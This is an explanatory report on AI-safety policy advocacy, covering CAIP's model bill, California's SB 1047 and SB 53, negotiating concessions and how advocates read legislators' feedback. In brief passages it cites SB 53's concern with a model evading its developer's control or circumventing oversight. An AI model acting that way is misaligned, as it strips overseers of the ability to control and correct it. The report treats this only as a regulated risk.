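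The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read most of the bill clause by clause for *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*. The bill sorted AI systems into four levels of concern. Developers would have needed separate permits for hardware, training a model, holding its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and deploying it. They would have had to apply again after a substantial change to the model, with a fast track for suitable cases. Officials would have scored each application and revised their criteria at least once a year.

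For systems of "extremely high" concern, the bill left the agency to define thresholds beyond which nobody could build or deploy a system, at least for the time being. CAIP did not campaign for a ban on superintelligence, but Mowshowitz read its bill as containing the legal means to impose something close to one.

CAIP revised the bill in April 2025, a few months after Republicans took control of the White House and both chambers of Congress. Green-Lowe says the new version was meant to be friendlier to Republicans by relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. Under this version, a developer would first have to convince an independent auditor that its safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. The agency, now called the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a permit to deploy the system.

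The revised bill also seems to have covered far fewer companies. The Center for AI Policy (2025) said the bill exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training, and AI with only limited uses. The 2024 version set the threshold for medium concern at 10^24 computing operations, which Mowshowitz thought too strict. The most advanced models of mid-2024 had already used about ten times that many, according to an estimate in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

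Some other provisions were quite detailed. Wholesalers would have had to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter, and the largest data centres would have had to check who their customers were. If several companies contributed to a catastrophe, a victim could have recovered the full damages from any of them, so a developer could not have avoided paying by passing responsibility to a partner with no money. Groups of people could have sued once they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. Green-Lowe's reason for adding liability on top of audits is that a company will always know things about its own systems that the government doesn't.

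The basic structure had changed less than the new emphasis on private auditors suggests. Developers would still have needed a federal permit from a new agency, and the government would still have had emergency powers. CAIP listed criminal liability among the key provisions in its 2024 announcement but did not mention it in the 2025 one, though the later bill may still have included it.

Green-Lowe's main argument for writing all this down is that Congress probably won't know what advocates want unless they say exactly what it is. A draft also lets people debate specific improvements and trade-offs. He wanted legislators to be familiar with the bill's ideas so that they would have a plan if a disaster suddenly made them willing to act. He did not expect Congress to pass the bill in any particular year.

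The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was arguably a small version of such a moment, but CAIP had run out of money a year earlier. The text of its bill remained, but most of the people who could have explained or updated it were gone. Like CAIP's bill, the 2026 proposals combine independent auditors with emergency powers. This is only weak evidence of influence, because others, including the drafters of California's SB 1047, had also suggested compulsory audits.

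In *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) admitted that its bill was ambitious for the Congress of the day and offered to help offices with a compromise or a small portion of it. Offices could leave CAIP's name off. CAIP also offered three "bite-sized" policies to anyone who wanted something easier. The previous year's set, in *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), covered cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblowers.

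### What critics do with a text

Critics of CAIP's 2024 bill soon found clauses to attack, including its severability clause. Such clauses are common and usually keep the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part. CAIP's version would have kept the rest only where that helped to reduce major security risks, and it would have let the court modify an unconstitutional clause instead of deleting it. Mowshowitz at first thought this looked bad but then decided it was sensible.

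He had more sympathy for an objection from Neil Chilson, a technology lawyer. Congress can overturn a new regulation, and the agency cannot then reissue it in substantially the same form. Under CAIP's bill, changing a penalty by 20% would have made the regulation count as different. Mowshowitz called this "shenanigans" and wanted the provision removed. CAIP could have dropped it without weakening the permits, so including it gave opponents an easy target for very little benefit.

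A commenter on Mowshowitz's article counted 50 or so measures in the bill that federal legislation had never contained before. The commenter thought there would turn out to be a good reason each had been avoided, and that if all were tried at once, nobody could tell which had failed. An acquaintance of Mowshowitz's with experience of getting political work done considered the bill professionally drafted and "a very good v1", but objected mainly to creating a new agency instead of using an existing one. CAIP kept the new agency in 2025, although Green-Lowe describes it as small.

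Trade associations have read later drafts just as closely. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, objected that the audits and data-sharing in the Great American AI Act could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A group that only warns of danger avoids objections to specific clauses, but it leaves a friendly legislator with no text to introduce.

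Criticism of a bill's wording can make the bill stricter as well as weaker. An early version of SB 1047 exempted developers who could give reasonable assurance, before training a model, that it would not have hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that nobody could test a model that did not exist yet. The Assembly's privacy committee also found the exemption confusing, but responded by removing it, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess the risks. After the Chamber complained that developers might be responsible for copies they had no control over, the committee limited the shutdown requirement to copies they controlled.

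A full bill can also tie a group to one party. A group can say that AI is dangerous without taking a position on whether a federal agency should do the inspecting, but a bill has to specify this, and Republicans and Democrats tend to disagree about it. CAIP tried to address this problem in its rewrite. The member who introduces the bill also brings a party label. These partisan ties are not inevitable, since Obernolte and Trahan worked across party lines on their draft.

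### Sponsors in California

In Congress, the sponsor of a bill is the member who introduces it. California calls that member the author, and uses "sponsor" for an outside group that proposes the bill or takes a leading part in promoting it. Official committee analyses name these sponsors, so an advocate's role is much more visible there than in Congress.

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, authored SB 1047. Its sponsors were the CAIS Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action, a group that campaigns on economic policy. A committee analysis from June 2024 gives a small example of how they worked with him. The bill exempted harms that would have been about as easy to cause without an advanced model. The committee noticed that this might excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, because the maker could have used a knife instead. Wiener and the sponsors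 explained that they had meant to exclude only information people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee rewrote the exemption along those lines, and Wiener promised further work because the new wording also had gaps.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that autumn and announced a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. The group recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Wiener then expanded another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the report. Encode and Economic Security California Action were again sponsors, joined by the Secure AI Project, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

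The sponsors had changed how they presented their case. In its July statement, Encode AI (2025) emphasised that the bill followed the governor's own experts and wrote into law commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. Those companies would have found it awkward to call their own commitments unworkable.

The table compares the June 2024 version of SB 1047, which changed again before the veto, with SB 53 as the committee described it in September 2025.

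| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main scope | Models trained with over 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million | The same number of operations, but most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Has to give reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | The developer writes and publishes its own plan, then has to follow it |
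| Dangerous models | No commercial or public use if the risk is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut down the model | No such duty |
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2028 | Voluntary |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Top civil penalty | 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, or 30% for later violations | $1 million |

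SB 1047 covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing, so its maximum penalty for a first violation, 10% of that cost, would have been at least $10 million. Under SB 53, the maximum for a violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

SB 53 itself had been stronger in the summer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists what Wiener gave up to address opponents' concerns. He dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, cut the top penalty from $10 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Instead of publishing risk assessments of models they used only internally, companies would send confidential summaries to the state's emergency office.

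The sponsors kept some of their main concerns in SB 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must also explain how they manage the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that it circumvents their oversight. But a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A break-in that hurt nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, would have to qualify as a reportable incident on other grounds.

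These concessions won over some of the industry. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after giving SB 1047 more cautious support, and Meta called the new law a positive step. The Chamber of Commerce and two other business groups, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, still opposed it, according to KQED.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern in other states, where the most demanding bills made little progress and modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. SB 53 gives some support to Soares's friend, who thought a milder SB 1047 might have passed. It isn't strong evidence, though, because besides a less strict bill, the governor now had a report from his own experts recommending much of what SB 53 contained. Newsom had announced that working group in his message vetoing SB 1047, so the more ambitious bill may have helped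 bring about the modest one.

A law that resembles industry practice can still be worth having. A company can quietly drop a voluntary promise, whereas under SB 53 a large developer that materially changes its safety plan must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk. But the state doesn't decide how safe a model has to be, so a company could publish a weak plan, follow it and still comply.

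### Deciding in advance what to give up

García Martínez advises advocates not to lose a policy over a minor provision. They should know which provisions the policy cannot work without, and be open about which ones they would concede. In her carbon example, someone who thinks both a tax and a trading scheme could work should be ready to accept either, even if they strongly prefer one.

Advocates will not agree on which provisions are essential. CAIP considered compulsory audits central to the whole scheme because they would have given auditors enough bargaining power to insist on proper access to a model. SB 53's sponsors continued to support the bill without audits. A year later, Encode and the Secure AI Project signed the letter to the Senate, which describes compulsory audits and government standards as the minimum for a federal law, though SB 53 has neither. The sponsors had apparently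 accepted one bill without these provisions and gone back to asking for both in the next.

The letter's third requirement, the protection of state laws, would keep SB 53 in force if Congress passed a weaker law. Anyone considering a concession can more easily accept a modest state law as a first step if a weaker federal law can't override it.

Concessions can also do more damage together than separately. Suppose regulators would catch half of all violations with audits and a tenth without them (these rates are invented). With audits and a $10 million penalty, the expected penalty for a violation is $5 million. Cutting the penalty to $1 million reduces that to $500,000, and dropping the audits as well reduces it to $100,000. An advocate who considered each change separately might accept both without noticing that together they cut the expected penalty by 98%.

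Being open about concessions is also risky, because a legislator who hears that a group would accept a smaller penalty may offer the smaller penalty straight away. An advocate can reduce this risk by naming the essential provisions early and discussing the others only when somebody asks for a change. Groups that sponsor a bill together also need to agree on which losses would make them withdraw their support. Otherwise, one group may still be praising the bill after its partners have decided it is no longer worth passing.

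### Which to bring

A legislator who has barely thought about AI needs to hear about the danger first, along with a small step they can take to address it. A complete bill would be wasted at this stage, especially on a peer with no staff to read it.

Principles suit a member who is already interested but has no control over a bill's wording. One page is enough for questioning a witness, writing to a committee chair or deciding whether to co-sponsor somebody else's bill. Principles also suit a broad coalition, which would probably break up if it had to agree on a definition of advanced AI.

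Committee counsels and members who have decided to legislate need exact language, though seldom a whole bill. Congress employs lawyers who turn members' ideas into statutory text, and an office that has a draft may only want a few lines improved. Green-Lowe reports that three senior members' offices accepted CAIP's edits to their bills. The edits included giving a safety office more power and protecting its officials' financial independence, but none of the bills passed. Green-Lowe doesn't name the members because that would breach Washington etiquette, so outsiders can't check his claim that the offices accepted the edits.

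This advice can change with the stage of the debate. When CAIP published its first bill in April 2024, Congress had little to compare it with, and a full draft could show what a comprehensive law might look like. In the autumn of 2026, a group with another complete bill is asking legislators to put aside a 269-page text that two of their colleagues have already negotiated. The group would probably get further by proposing changes to that text. After a disaster, a complete bill could become more useful again, because legislators in a hurry may take whatever workable text is ready.

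What advocates can bring also depends on their expertise. Green-Lowe had been a product safety litigator and had advised organisations on regulatory compliance, yet a sympathetic reader still wanted clauses removed from his bill. Few volunteers working a few hours a week could draft a statute, but they can bring a bill that a larger group has written and explain why they support it. García Martínez recommends that advocates admit when a question is outside their expertise. A volunteer can then offer to put the staffer in touch with the people who wrote the clause.

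## What feedback advocates seek from legislators and how they read it

Advocates also use briefings to learn from the people they are trying to persuade. According to Orpheus and hath, Orpheus had three aims for the 2023 trip to Washington besides raising awareness of AI risk: to find out how congressional offices thought about the risk, to learn their priorities on AI, and to get reactions to policy ideas that Orpheus was preparing for a federal consultation.

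### What an advocate can find out

The simplest feedback advocates look for is whether the listener understood the explanation. Basic questions show where the advocate skipped a step. García Martínez found that parliamentarians and their staff welcomed a meeting where they could ask "silly questions". When someone just says "that won't happen", the response is less useful, so she asks what they are assuming, for example that a company's board would stop any dangerous project. She thinks people often leave such beliefs unspoken until they block the conversation.

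Someone can understand the danger and still think the proposed remedy wouldn't work. Orpheus wanted to know how policymakers would react to a body overseeing the most advanced AI, including where in government it would sit and what information it would examine. Many staffers asked to see the licensing scheme written as a bill, which suggests that they found it hard to judge as an idea. Orpheus had little time to use these reactions, because the consultation closed in June 2023.

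Ted Lieu, the only sitting legislator who had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign, has given some of the bluntest feedback on policy. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that he had said he was "freaked out" by frontier AI and called for regulation. A year later he was co-chairing the House AI task force and was no longer convinced that Congress had to crack down on advanced AI. He told Politico that being scared was not enough, and that to legislate he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm". Although he was speaking to a reporter, advocates could use his answer because he was a sympathetic member and explained what he still needed to know.

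Advocates also want to know what an office already plans to do. About 10% of the offices Orpheus visited said their member was very interested in AI and was considering introducing a bill or helping to lead someone else's. That would be five to seven offices if each of the 50 to 70 meetings was with a different office. Most of the others lacked the staff or the interest to take the lead. An advocate who learns this early can concentrate on the few offices that might act.

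Finally, staffers can suggest other people worth meeting. Orpheus introduced several of the most sympathetic staffers to other people and stayed in touch with some of them. Orpheus thought most of the trip's value probably came from finding these allies and starting to get to know them.

### Why polite replies are poor evidence

Advocates mostly hear pleasant things at the end of a meeting. Orpheus pointed out that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and won't tell them they were idiots or wasted everyone's time. García Martínez gives the same warning about British parliamentarians and their staff. An office gains nothing by offending a visitor who might be a voter or complain to one.

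Advocates can misread even sincere praise, because staffers may be grateful for an explanation without wanting their office to act on it. In 2023 many staffers warmly thanked Orpheus for explaining AI to them. Some seemed really worried about extinction and told Orpheus they were glad someone else was thinking about it, but they had no plans to work on it themselves and didn't expect their member to either.

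Refusals can also be polite. One national security professional who was asked to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* said there was no time, and Nate Soares of MIRI acknowledged that this might have been a polite way of showing no interest. García Martínez is more hopeful about people who ignore her emails and presumes they are busy.

Advocates can make it easier for people to disagree. One commenter on Soares's essay recommends showing that you are interested in the other person's view and will be fine however they respond, so that they can relax and give their true objections. The commenter also advises against treating a claim as obvious when the listener may never have considered it, because the listener then has no comfortable way to ask why anyone believes it. The commenter learned this when a blogger criticised a talk they had given, which was meant to invite challenges, for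 treating strange beliefs as obvious.

This is awkward for Soares, who wants advocates to speak as if the danger were obvious and serious. He replied that he was not asking anyone to pretend to be certain and that it helps to consider what the listener already believes. An advocate can state a worry plainly and then ask which part sounds least convincing.

### Signals that take some effort

Because it is easy to say supportive things, advocates pay more attention to what people do afterwards. García Martínez looks for parliamentarians who support the campaign publicly, introduce a colleague or offer to sponsor an event in Parliament. Orpheus also valued introductions, as well as staffers who shared work their office was drafting, sent more questions later or wanted to collaborate on a proposal. Only a minority did any of this, but Orpheus believed that this minority accounted for most of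 the trip's impact.

These tangible signals are informative because someone who was only being polite would probably not bother to give them. Some are still easy to misread. A staffer may introduce an advocate to a colleague because the colleague would be interested, or because it is a quick way to hand off a visitor. Sharing an unpublished draft is stronger evidence of interest, since the office takes a risk by letting an outsider see it.

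Advocates should also be careful about what they infer from a legislator's support. Lieu had publicly signed a warning about extinction but still did not think it justified a law. The members of Congress who praised Soares's book privately but would not endorse it may have been sincere, but their praise did not show that they would do anything in public.

ControlAI counts public acts to avoid relying on impressions. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour report 120 supporters of its campaign statement (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). They later added a more demanding measure, which counts individual lawmakers' public declarations that explicitly mention extinction risk from AI or preventing superintelligence. A declaration counts only if ControlAI's staff had already briefed the lawmaker. The British total was 21, so at most 21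 of the 120 supporters, fewer than a fifth, had made a declaration that counted.

Miotti and colleagues argue that the numbers are so clear that even a new graduate can work on raising them without any danger of self-deception about progress. The numbers do make it harder to mistake a friendly chat for success, but they don't remove the danger entirely. An adviser whose job is to increase the number of signatures could spend more time on legislators who were already likely to sign, and the total would rise without the briefing getting any better. A frightening news story could also raise the total.

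### Testing a pitch on staffers

García Martínez prefers to try new arguments on staffers. Part of their job is to filter and condense information for their MP, so they want to get the message right. She finds that they ask more questions than MPs do, say what they haven't understood and often tell her directly what works. A weak example also does less harm with a staffer than in what may be the only meeting with an MP.

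This seems to contradict the warning that staffers are too polite to criticise, but they may be candid about some things and not others. A staffer who has to summarise the meeting for an MP has a reason to admit that "superintelligence" was confusing, but none to call the meeting pointless. An advocate will therefore learn more by asking which part would be hard to explain to the MP than by asking whether the briefing was useful.

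ControlAI has had relatively few chances to do this in Britain, where only a tenth of García Martínez's first briefings were with staffers alone. Advocates in Washington, by contrast, mostly meet staffers and may not find out how the member would respond. Orpheus suggests that advocates practise before any real meeting by role-playing with policymakers they already know and asking them to be blunt.

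García Martínez brings a notebook to record questions and comments about the message. She once wrote so frantically that a parliamentarian became slightly uneasy, perhaps because the remark was not meant to go further. She now recommends writing calmly and discreetly, and only the key words needed to recall the exchange. She also watches for when the other person writes something down, without trying to see what it is. A note made just after a key point often suggests interest, but it could equally be a doubt to check later.

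To improve the pitch, García Martínez keeps about 80% of it the same and uses the rest to try new arguments or examples. Keeping most of it fixed preserves the explanations that already work and makes meetings easier to compare. She advises against building the core of the pitch around current events, such as Britain's refusal to support the declaration at the 2025 Paris AI summit, because people soon stop asking about them.

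Miotti says that ControlAI improves its briefing every week using feedback from meetings, and spreads each change through the organisation. Signatures alone could not guide such frequent changes. If a third of legislators sign after the usual briefing, and an adviser tries a new example in five meetings, three or more will sign about 21% of the time even if the new example makes no difference. To reliably detect an improvement from a third to a half, by the usual statistical standards, ControlAI would need around 135 meetings with each version of the pitch, or 270 in total. It had held about 160 in the UK by May 2026.

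So the weekly changes have to depend mostly on softer evidence, such as a confused question or a moment when someone stops listening. This evidence is good enough for finding an unclear sentence but much less reliable for deciding which argument will persuade a legislator to act. De Simone, who lobbied Congress for PauseAI US, concluded after speaking to 16 offices that wording mattered a great deal, and that a pause should sound "pro-safe innovation". He may be right, but 16 offices are too few to show it. He also gets feedback on messaging from people in allied groups, who can spot jargon but may miss the same problems he does.

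### The prediction about "extinction"

In the best-known case of bad feedback in this field, ControlAI showed its draft statement to some staffers and MPs before launching its British campaign. The first sentence contained the word "extinction", and García Martínez recalls that they all said nobody would sign a statement with that word in it.

She found this discouraging and at times believed they were right. But the sentence reported how leading AI experts had described the risk. She didn't think she knew better than the experts and didn't want to change their message, so she kept the word. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had supported the statement.

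García Martínez concluded that it is easy to give early feedback too much weight, especially when it is unwelcome. She now asks how many people it came from. If the point is peripheral and ignoring the advice could do harm, she will change course on limited evidence. She wants far more evidence before reconsidering a message she cares deeply about. She thinks this matters most at the start of a campaign, when there is little feedback and following all of it could dilute the idea until nothing is left. She does not say how many staffers and MPs made the prediction, so readers cannot apply her test to it.

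A larger sample might not have helped. The staffers and MPs were guessing what other people would do, and people who work in the same building tend to share assumptions about what is politically possible, so 20 of them might have given the same wrong answer. ControlAI got better evidence when it eventually asked a few members to sign. Staffers can reliably report that a sentence confused them, but this episode suggests that they are worse at predicting which sentences members will sign.

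The prediction was clearly wrong as García Martínez reports it. A milder version, that most members would not sign, would have been right, since about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, had signed by May 2026. The word "extinction" did not prevent the campaign from winning support, but we can't tell whether it helped, because nobody knows how many would have signed a statement without it.

### How many refusals are enough

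If one in three legislators would sign when asked, as ControlAI reported in 2025, the chance that five in a row refuse is two-thirds to the fifth power, or about 13%. An unlucky advocate could therefore give up on a message that works. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of meetings and for less effective messages.

| Legislators asked | All refuse if 1 in 3 would sign | All refuse if 1 in 10 would sign | All refuse if 1 in 50 would sign |
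|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 81% | 96% |
| 5 | 13% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 2% | 35% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 12% | 67% |

Two refusals provide almost no evidence. Ten would strongly suggest that the true acceptance rate is well below a third, though they would still be consistent with a rate of one in ten.

The 13% is the chance of five refusals if one in three legislators would sign, not the chance that the message is good. An advocate might start out thinking it equally likely that one in three would sign or that only one in 50 would. Five refusals are about seven times as likely in the second case, so the advocate should now put the chance of the better case at about 13%, which matches the first figure only by coincidence. If the sixth legislator signs, that chance rises to about 71%, because a signature would be very unlikely if only one in 50 would sign. It is therefore reasonable to keep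 asking after five refusals, but they are still evidence that the message rarely works.

The calculation assumes that legislators decide independently and are all equally likely to sign. In practice they talk to one another, and the first ones ControlAI asked had no fellow supporters to reassure them. A run of early refusals may show that nobody wants to go first, or it could result from asking five members of the same faction.

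### When unwelcome feedback is right

García Martínez's higher bar for core messages makes sense as a matter of honesty. An MP's discomfort with the word "extinction" is hardly evidence about whether AI could cause it, and an advocate who believes it could shouldn't pretend otherwise. But it is quite good evidence about whether the message persuades that MP. An advocate who confuses the two questions may keep using a failing message because they mistake criticism of it for a request to abandon their belief.

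The American volunteer's *cheat sheet* turns the lesson of this episode into a few short rules, which include persisting, not giving early feedback too much weight and remembering that the people who objected to "extinction" were wrong. A volunteer who holds three meetings a year will never have a large sample, so they could use these rules to dismiss every criticism as early feedback. Volunteers could avoid this by pooling their results. People also tell the story because it ended well, and advocates who ignored similar advice and failed are less likely to have published an account.

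Strong beliefs also affect how advocates read ambiguous remarks. Soares and his friends disagreed about two of them. On a podcast, Senator Cruz asked Elon Musk, somewhat dismissively, how real the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity was. JD Vance, asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some of the friends took both remarks as bad signs, but Soares took them as good signs because the politicians were at least engaging with the real issue. His standard seems to count almost any remark as progress, since it counts both a dismissive question and a worried answer.

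ControlAI faces a similar difficulty. Miotti and colleagues believe that the main obstacle to a ban on superintelligence is that politicians have not heard about the danger, and that most people find it intuitive once somebody explains it. On that view, a lack of support is a reason to hold more briefings. Yet by the group's own conversion rate, slightly more than half of the legislators who were not already supporters did not sign after a briefing. They had heard about the danger, so something else must have held them back. García Martínez describes several objections she has met, but does not say how many refusals each one explained. A tally of the reasons for refusal would show whether legislators doubted the risk, disliked the wording or never signed statements at all.

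Some of the evidence against leading with extinction comes from outside Parliament. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, reports a March 2026 trial by the Social Change Lab with 3,467 British adults. The researchers randomly assigned people to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The scores are probably relative to the top one, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14% of people would act.

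This is better evidence than an advocate could collect in meetings, because the researchers assigned the messages at random and the participants had no visiting advocate to be polite to. But the participants were members of the public, not legislators, and the essay acknowledges that ControlAI persuaded over 100 parliamentarians by talking about extinction. The two results are compatible, and the experiment's result would be a problem mainly for the part of ControlAI's work that depends on ordinary people writing to their representatives.

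Legislators who never accept a meeting are even harder to learn from. Only about one in ten British legislators seems to have met ControlAI, and the conversion rate in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, excludes the rest. Some were busy, but others may have read the invitation and decided the subject was absurd.

Leaving out legislators who don't accept an invitation can make a worse message look better. Suppose an advocate sends a mild invitation to 100 legislators, and 20 accept and six of them sign, a conversion rate of 30%. The advocate then sends a blunter invitation to 100 similar legislators, and only ten accept, but five of them sign. The rate rises to 50%, but the number of signatures falls. Advocates can guard against this by also counting signatures per invitation and recording everyone they approach. Soares and his co-author tried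 to keep such a record in a table while seeking endorsements for their book, but he says it "quickly devolved into chaos". He couldn't recall any failures among approaches made through distant personal connections, but thought there had probably been a few.

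## What legislators ask advocates to provide

When an advocate suggests a policy, a legislator's staff may ask for draft bill text, a one-page summary to show the legislator, or the names of groups that would object. Agencies and committees also request input publicly, by inviting comments or calling witnesses. The fullest accounts of these requests come from the US.

### Drafts, summaries and explanations

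In 2023, staffers asked Orpheus for a draft bill setting out the licensing scheme, but Orpheus had none. Orpheus and hath say that offices like to see a short version of a regulatory idea written like a bill, and that people seemed to take advocates more seriously when they had one. Orpheus would bring a draft next time if the Center for AI Safety were comfortable with it.

A proposal for "licensing" is vague until it specifies which developers need a licence, which agency issues it and what happens to a company that goes ahead without one. A staffer who has these details in writing can ask a committee lawyer whether the proposal would work, or compare it with a bill the member already supports. A page or two is enough, so an advocate can meet the request without drafting a complete bill like CAIP's.

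When a charity urges a legislator to support specific wording, this usually counts towards its lobbying limit, even before anyone introduces the wording as a bill. US tax rules exempt technical advice that a committee has requested in writing, so it helps a charity to get a committee's request in writing before giving advice.

A one-page summary is for people who will never read the bill, often including the member. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), a handout on the Obernolte-Trahan discussion draft, begins by explaining that the draft would override state laws on AI "development" but leave "deployment" to the states. It concedes that this division has some appeal, argues that it breaks down in practice, and then defines a developer and a deployer. A staffer could brief the member from this without opening the draft. The title also names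 issues that matter to many members who have never thought about superintelligence.

But a handout like this is also an argument, and a staffer who had only one document on the draft would get a misleadingly simple answer about which state laws it would preempt. ARI warns that the draft could nullify a wide range of state laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office named far fewer: a California law on training data, part of another on watermarking, and the frontier safety laws of three states. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, found no consensus on the question. He called the draft's key phrase relatively narrow but doubted that courts would limit it to the frontier safety laws.

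Staffers also ask advocates to explain AI, because they have to advise a member on it alongside perhaps a hundred other priorities. Orpheus thought that answering their questions mainly moved AI up that list. The office may also call the advocate again later. Green-Lowe says legislative directors and committee counsels routinely contacted CAIP for advice, and he expected them to do so again if a serious AI incident made them consider strong legislation.

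### "What does group X think about your policy?"

Green-Lowe lists who supports or opposes a bill among the questions CAIP heard most often. He explains that most offices want to support only bills with a good chance of passing, and that a bill's chances can depend on its supporters and opponents. A staffer who recommends a bill without knowing that an important union opposes it could waste weeks of work and embarrass the member.

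To answer the question, CAIP had to talk to people outside AI safety, including technology companies, open-source developers, academics, AI ethics groups and the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record labels. These conversations sometimes improved its proposals, because another group could suggest a change that would help it without compromising CAIP's aims. Even when a group disagreed with CAIP, CAIP could show staffers that it had considered the objections.

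The answer has to be precise, as the reactions to the Great American AI Act show. The draft would have barred states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, opposed any attempt to restrict the states, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but also opposed preemption.

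Bullock thought an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the draft, or at least stop opposing it, if it clearly overrode only the state laws that it replaced with federal equivalents. This was more useful to the sponsors than hearing only that civil society opposed the draft, because it identified an amendment that could win over some of the opponents.

Groups also offer evidence about a member's own voters. On the day the draft came out, the Tech Oversight Project, which was campaigning against it, released surveys of the two sponsors' districts. According to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, 56% of people in Obernolte's district opposed his "efforts to weaken California's AI laws governing catastrophic risk", and 63% in Trahan's felt the same about their state's laws. Few people would say they want to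 weaken a law against catastrophes, so the sponsors could reasonably have wanted a poll with more neutral wording.

### Help with an office's own bills

Some offices already have a bill and want someone to check it. On a page for congressional staff, the Center for AI Policy offered to review drafts on any AI topic and to suggest edits discreetly, with no need for public acknowledgment. Three offices accepted its changes and got help with details that a generalist might miss, such as whether the agency given new powers could use them effectively.

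Sponsors want to publicize endorsements, which they can cite to colleagues and reporters. CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills, and Green-Lowe says three of the sponsoring offices quoted its endorsement in full in their press releases. CAIP's page lists seven bills whose sponsors published its endorsement in some form. The sponsors came from both parties, and one of the bills was an earlier AI bill by Obernolte.

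Green-Lowe's main example is a 2024 bill he calls the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, apparently the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act listed on CAIP's page. It would have provided $5 million to develop ways for laboratories to check who was buying synthetic DNA. The worry was that a terrorist could use AI to design a biological weapon and have the genetic sequence sent to a throwaway address. CAIP was the only organisation listed as an endorser. Green-Lowe argues that when nobody endorses such a bill, Congress concludes that experts don't consider the risk important and saves its political capital for something else.

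Endorsing the bill therefore seems worthwhile, since it takes little effort. But one small group's endorsement isn't evidence of broad support, and a sceptical colleague might have noticed how few groups had endorsed it. A group may also endorse a bill without thinking it sufficient. CAIP called Mitt Romney's bill "excellent policy", although Green-Lowe thought its scope was too narrow.

In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of part of their draft. Within a week, Trahan's office published *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise from people at nine organisations. Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Many of the statements also mentioned flaws, and the office left these in, which probably makes the praise more convincing. The collection did not include ARI's more critical statement. Two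 of the organisations, Fathom and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), promote independent checks on AI companies, so they had an added reason to like a bill that would make such checks compulsory.

Offices also ask for proposals they can add to the bills Congress is almost certain to pass each year: the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy, and the appropriations bills that fund the government. Several offices invited CAIP to suggest AI safety measures for the 2026 versions, and it submitted 15. Green-Lowe was still following up on them when he wrote. The number is evidence of the offices' interest, but he does not report that any became law.

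People who want less regulation use the same bills. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) says Congress removed a clause that would have overridden state AI laws from the defence bill after state legislators, attorneys general and the public objected. So advocacy groups may need to read the defence bill even when they have nothing to add to it.

### The 2023 consultation on AI accountability

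The consultation that took Orpheus to Washington came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president. In April 2023 it asked how audits, assessments and certifications could help people trust AI systems. It received more than 1,400 comments, including from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety included the licensing idea in its response.

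The NTIA had not proposed any rules, so the comments had no draft text to change. Its final report, published in March 2024, recommended that federal agencies require independent audits and inspections of high-risk AI systems, but it did not recommend a licensing scheme for developers. The Center may have helped persuade the agency that voluntary checks were not enough, but many others had written about audits, and nobody could identify the influence of one response among 1,400.

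An agency like the NTIA is supposed to read long responses, but congressional staffers have little time for them. A group that answers a consultation can also condense its response into a one-page summary for legislators and a few clauses of draft text.

### Seven weeks of comments on the Great American AI Act

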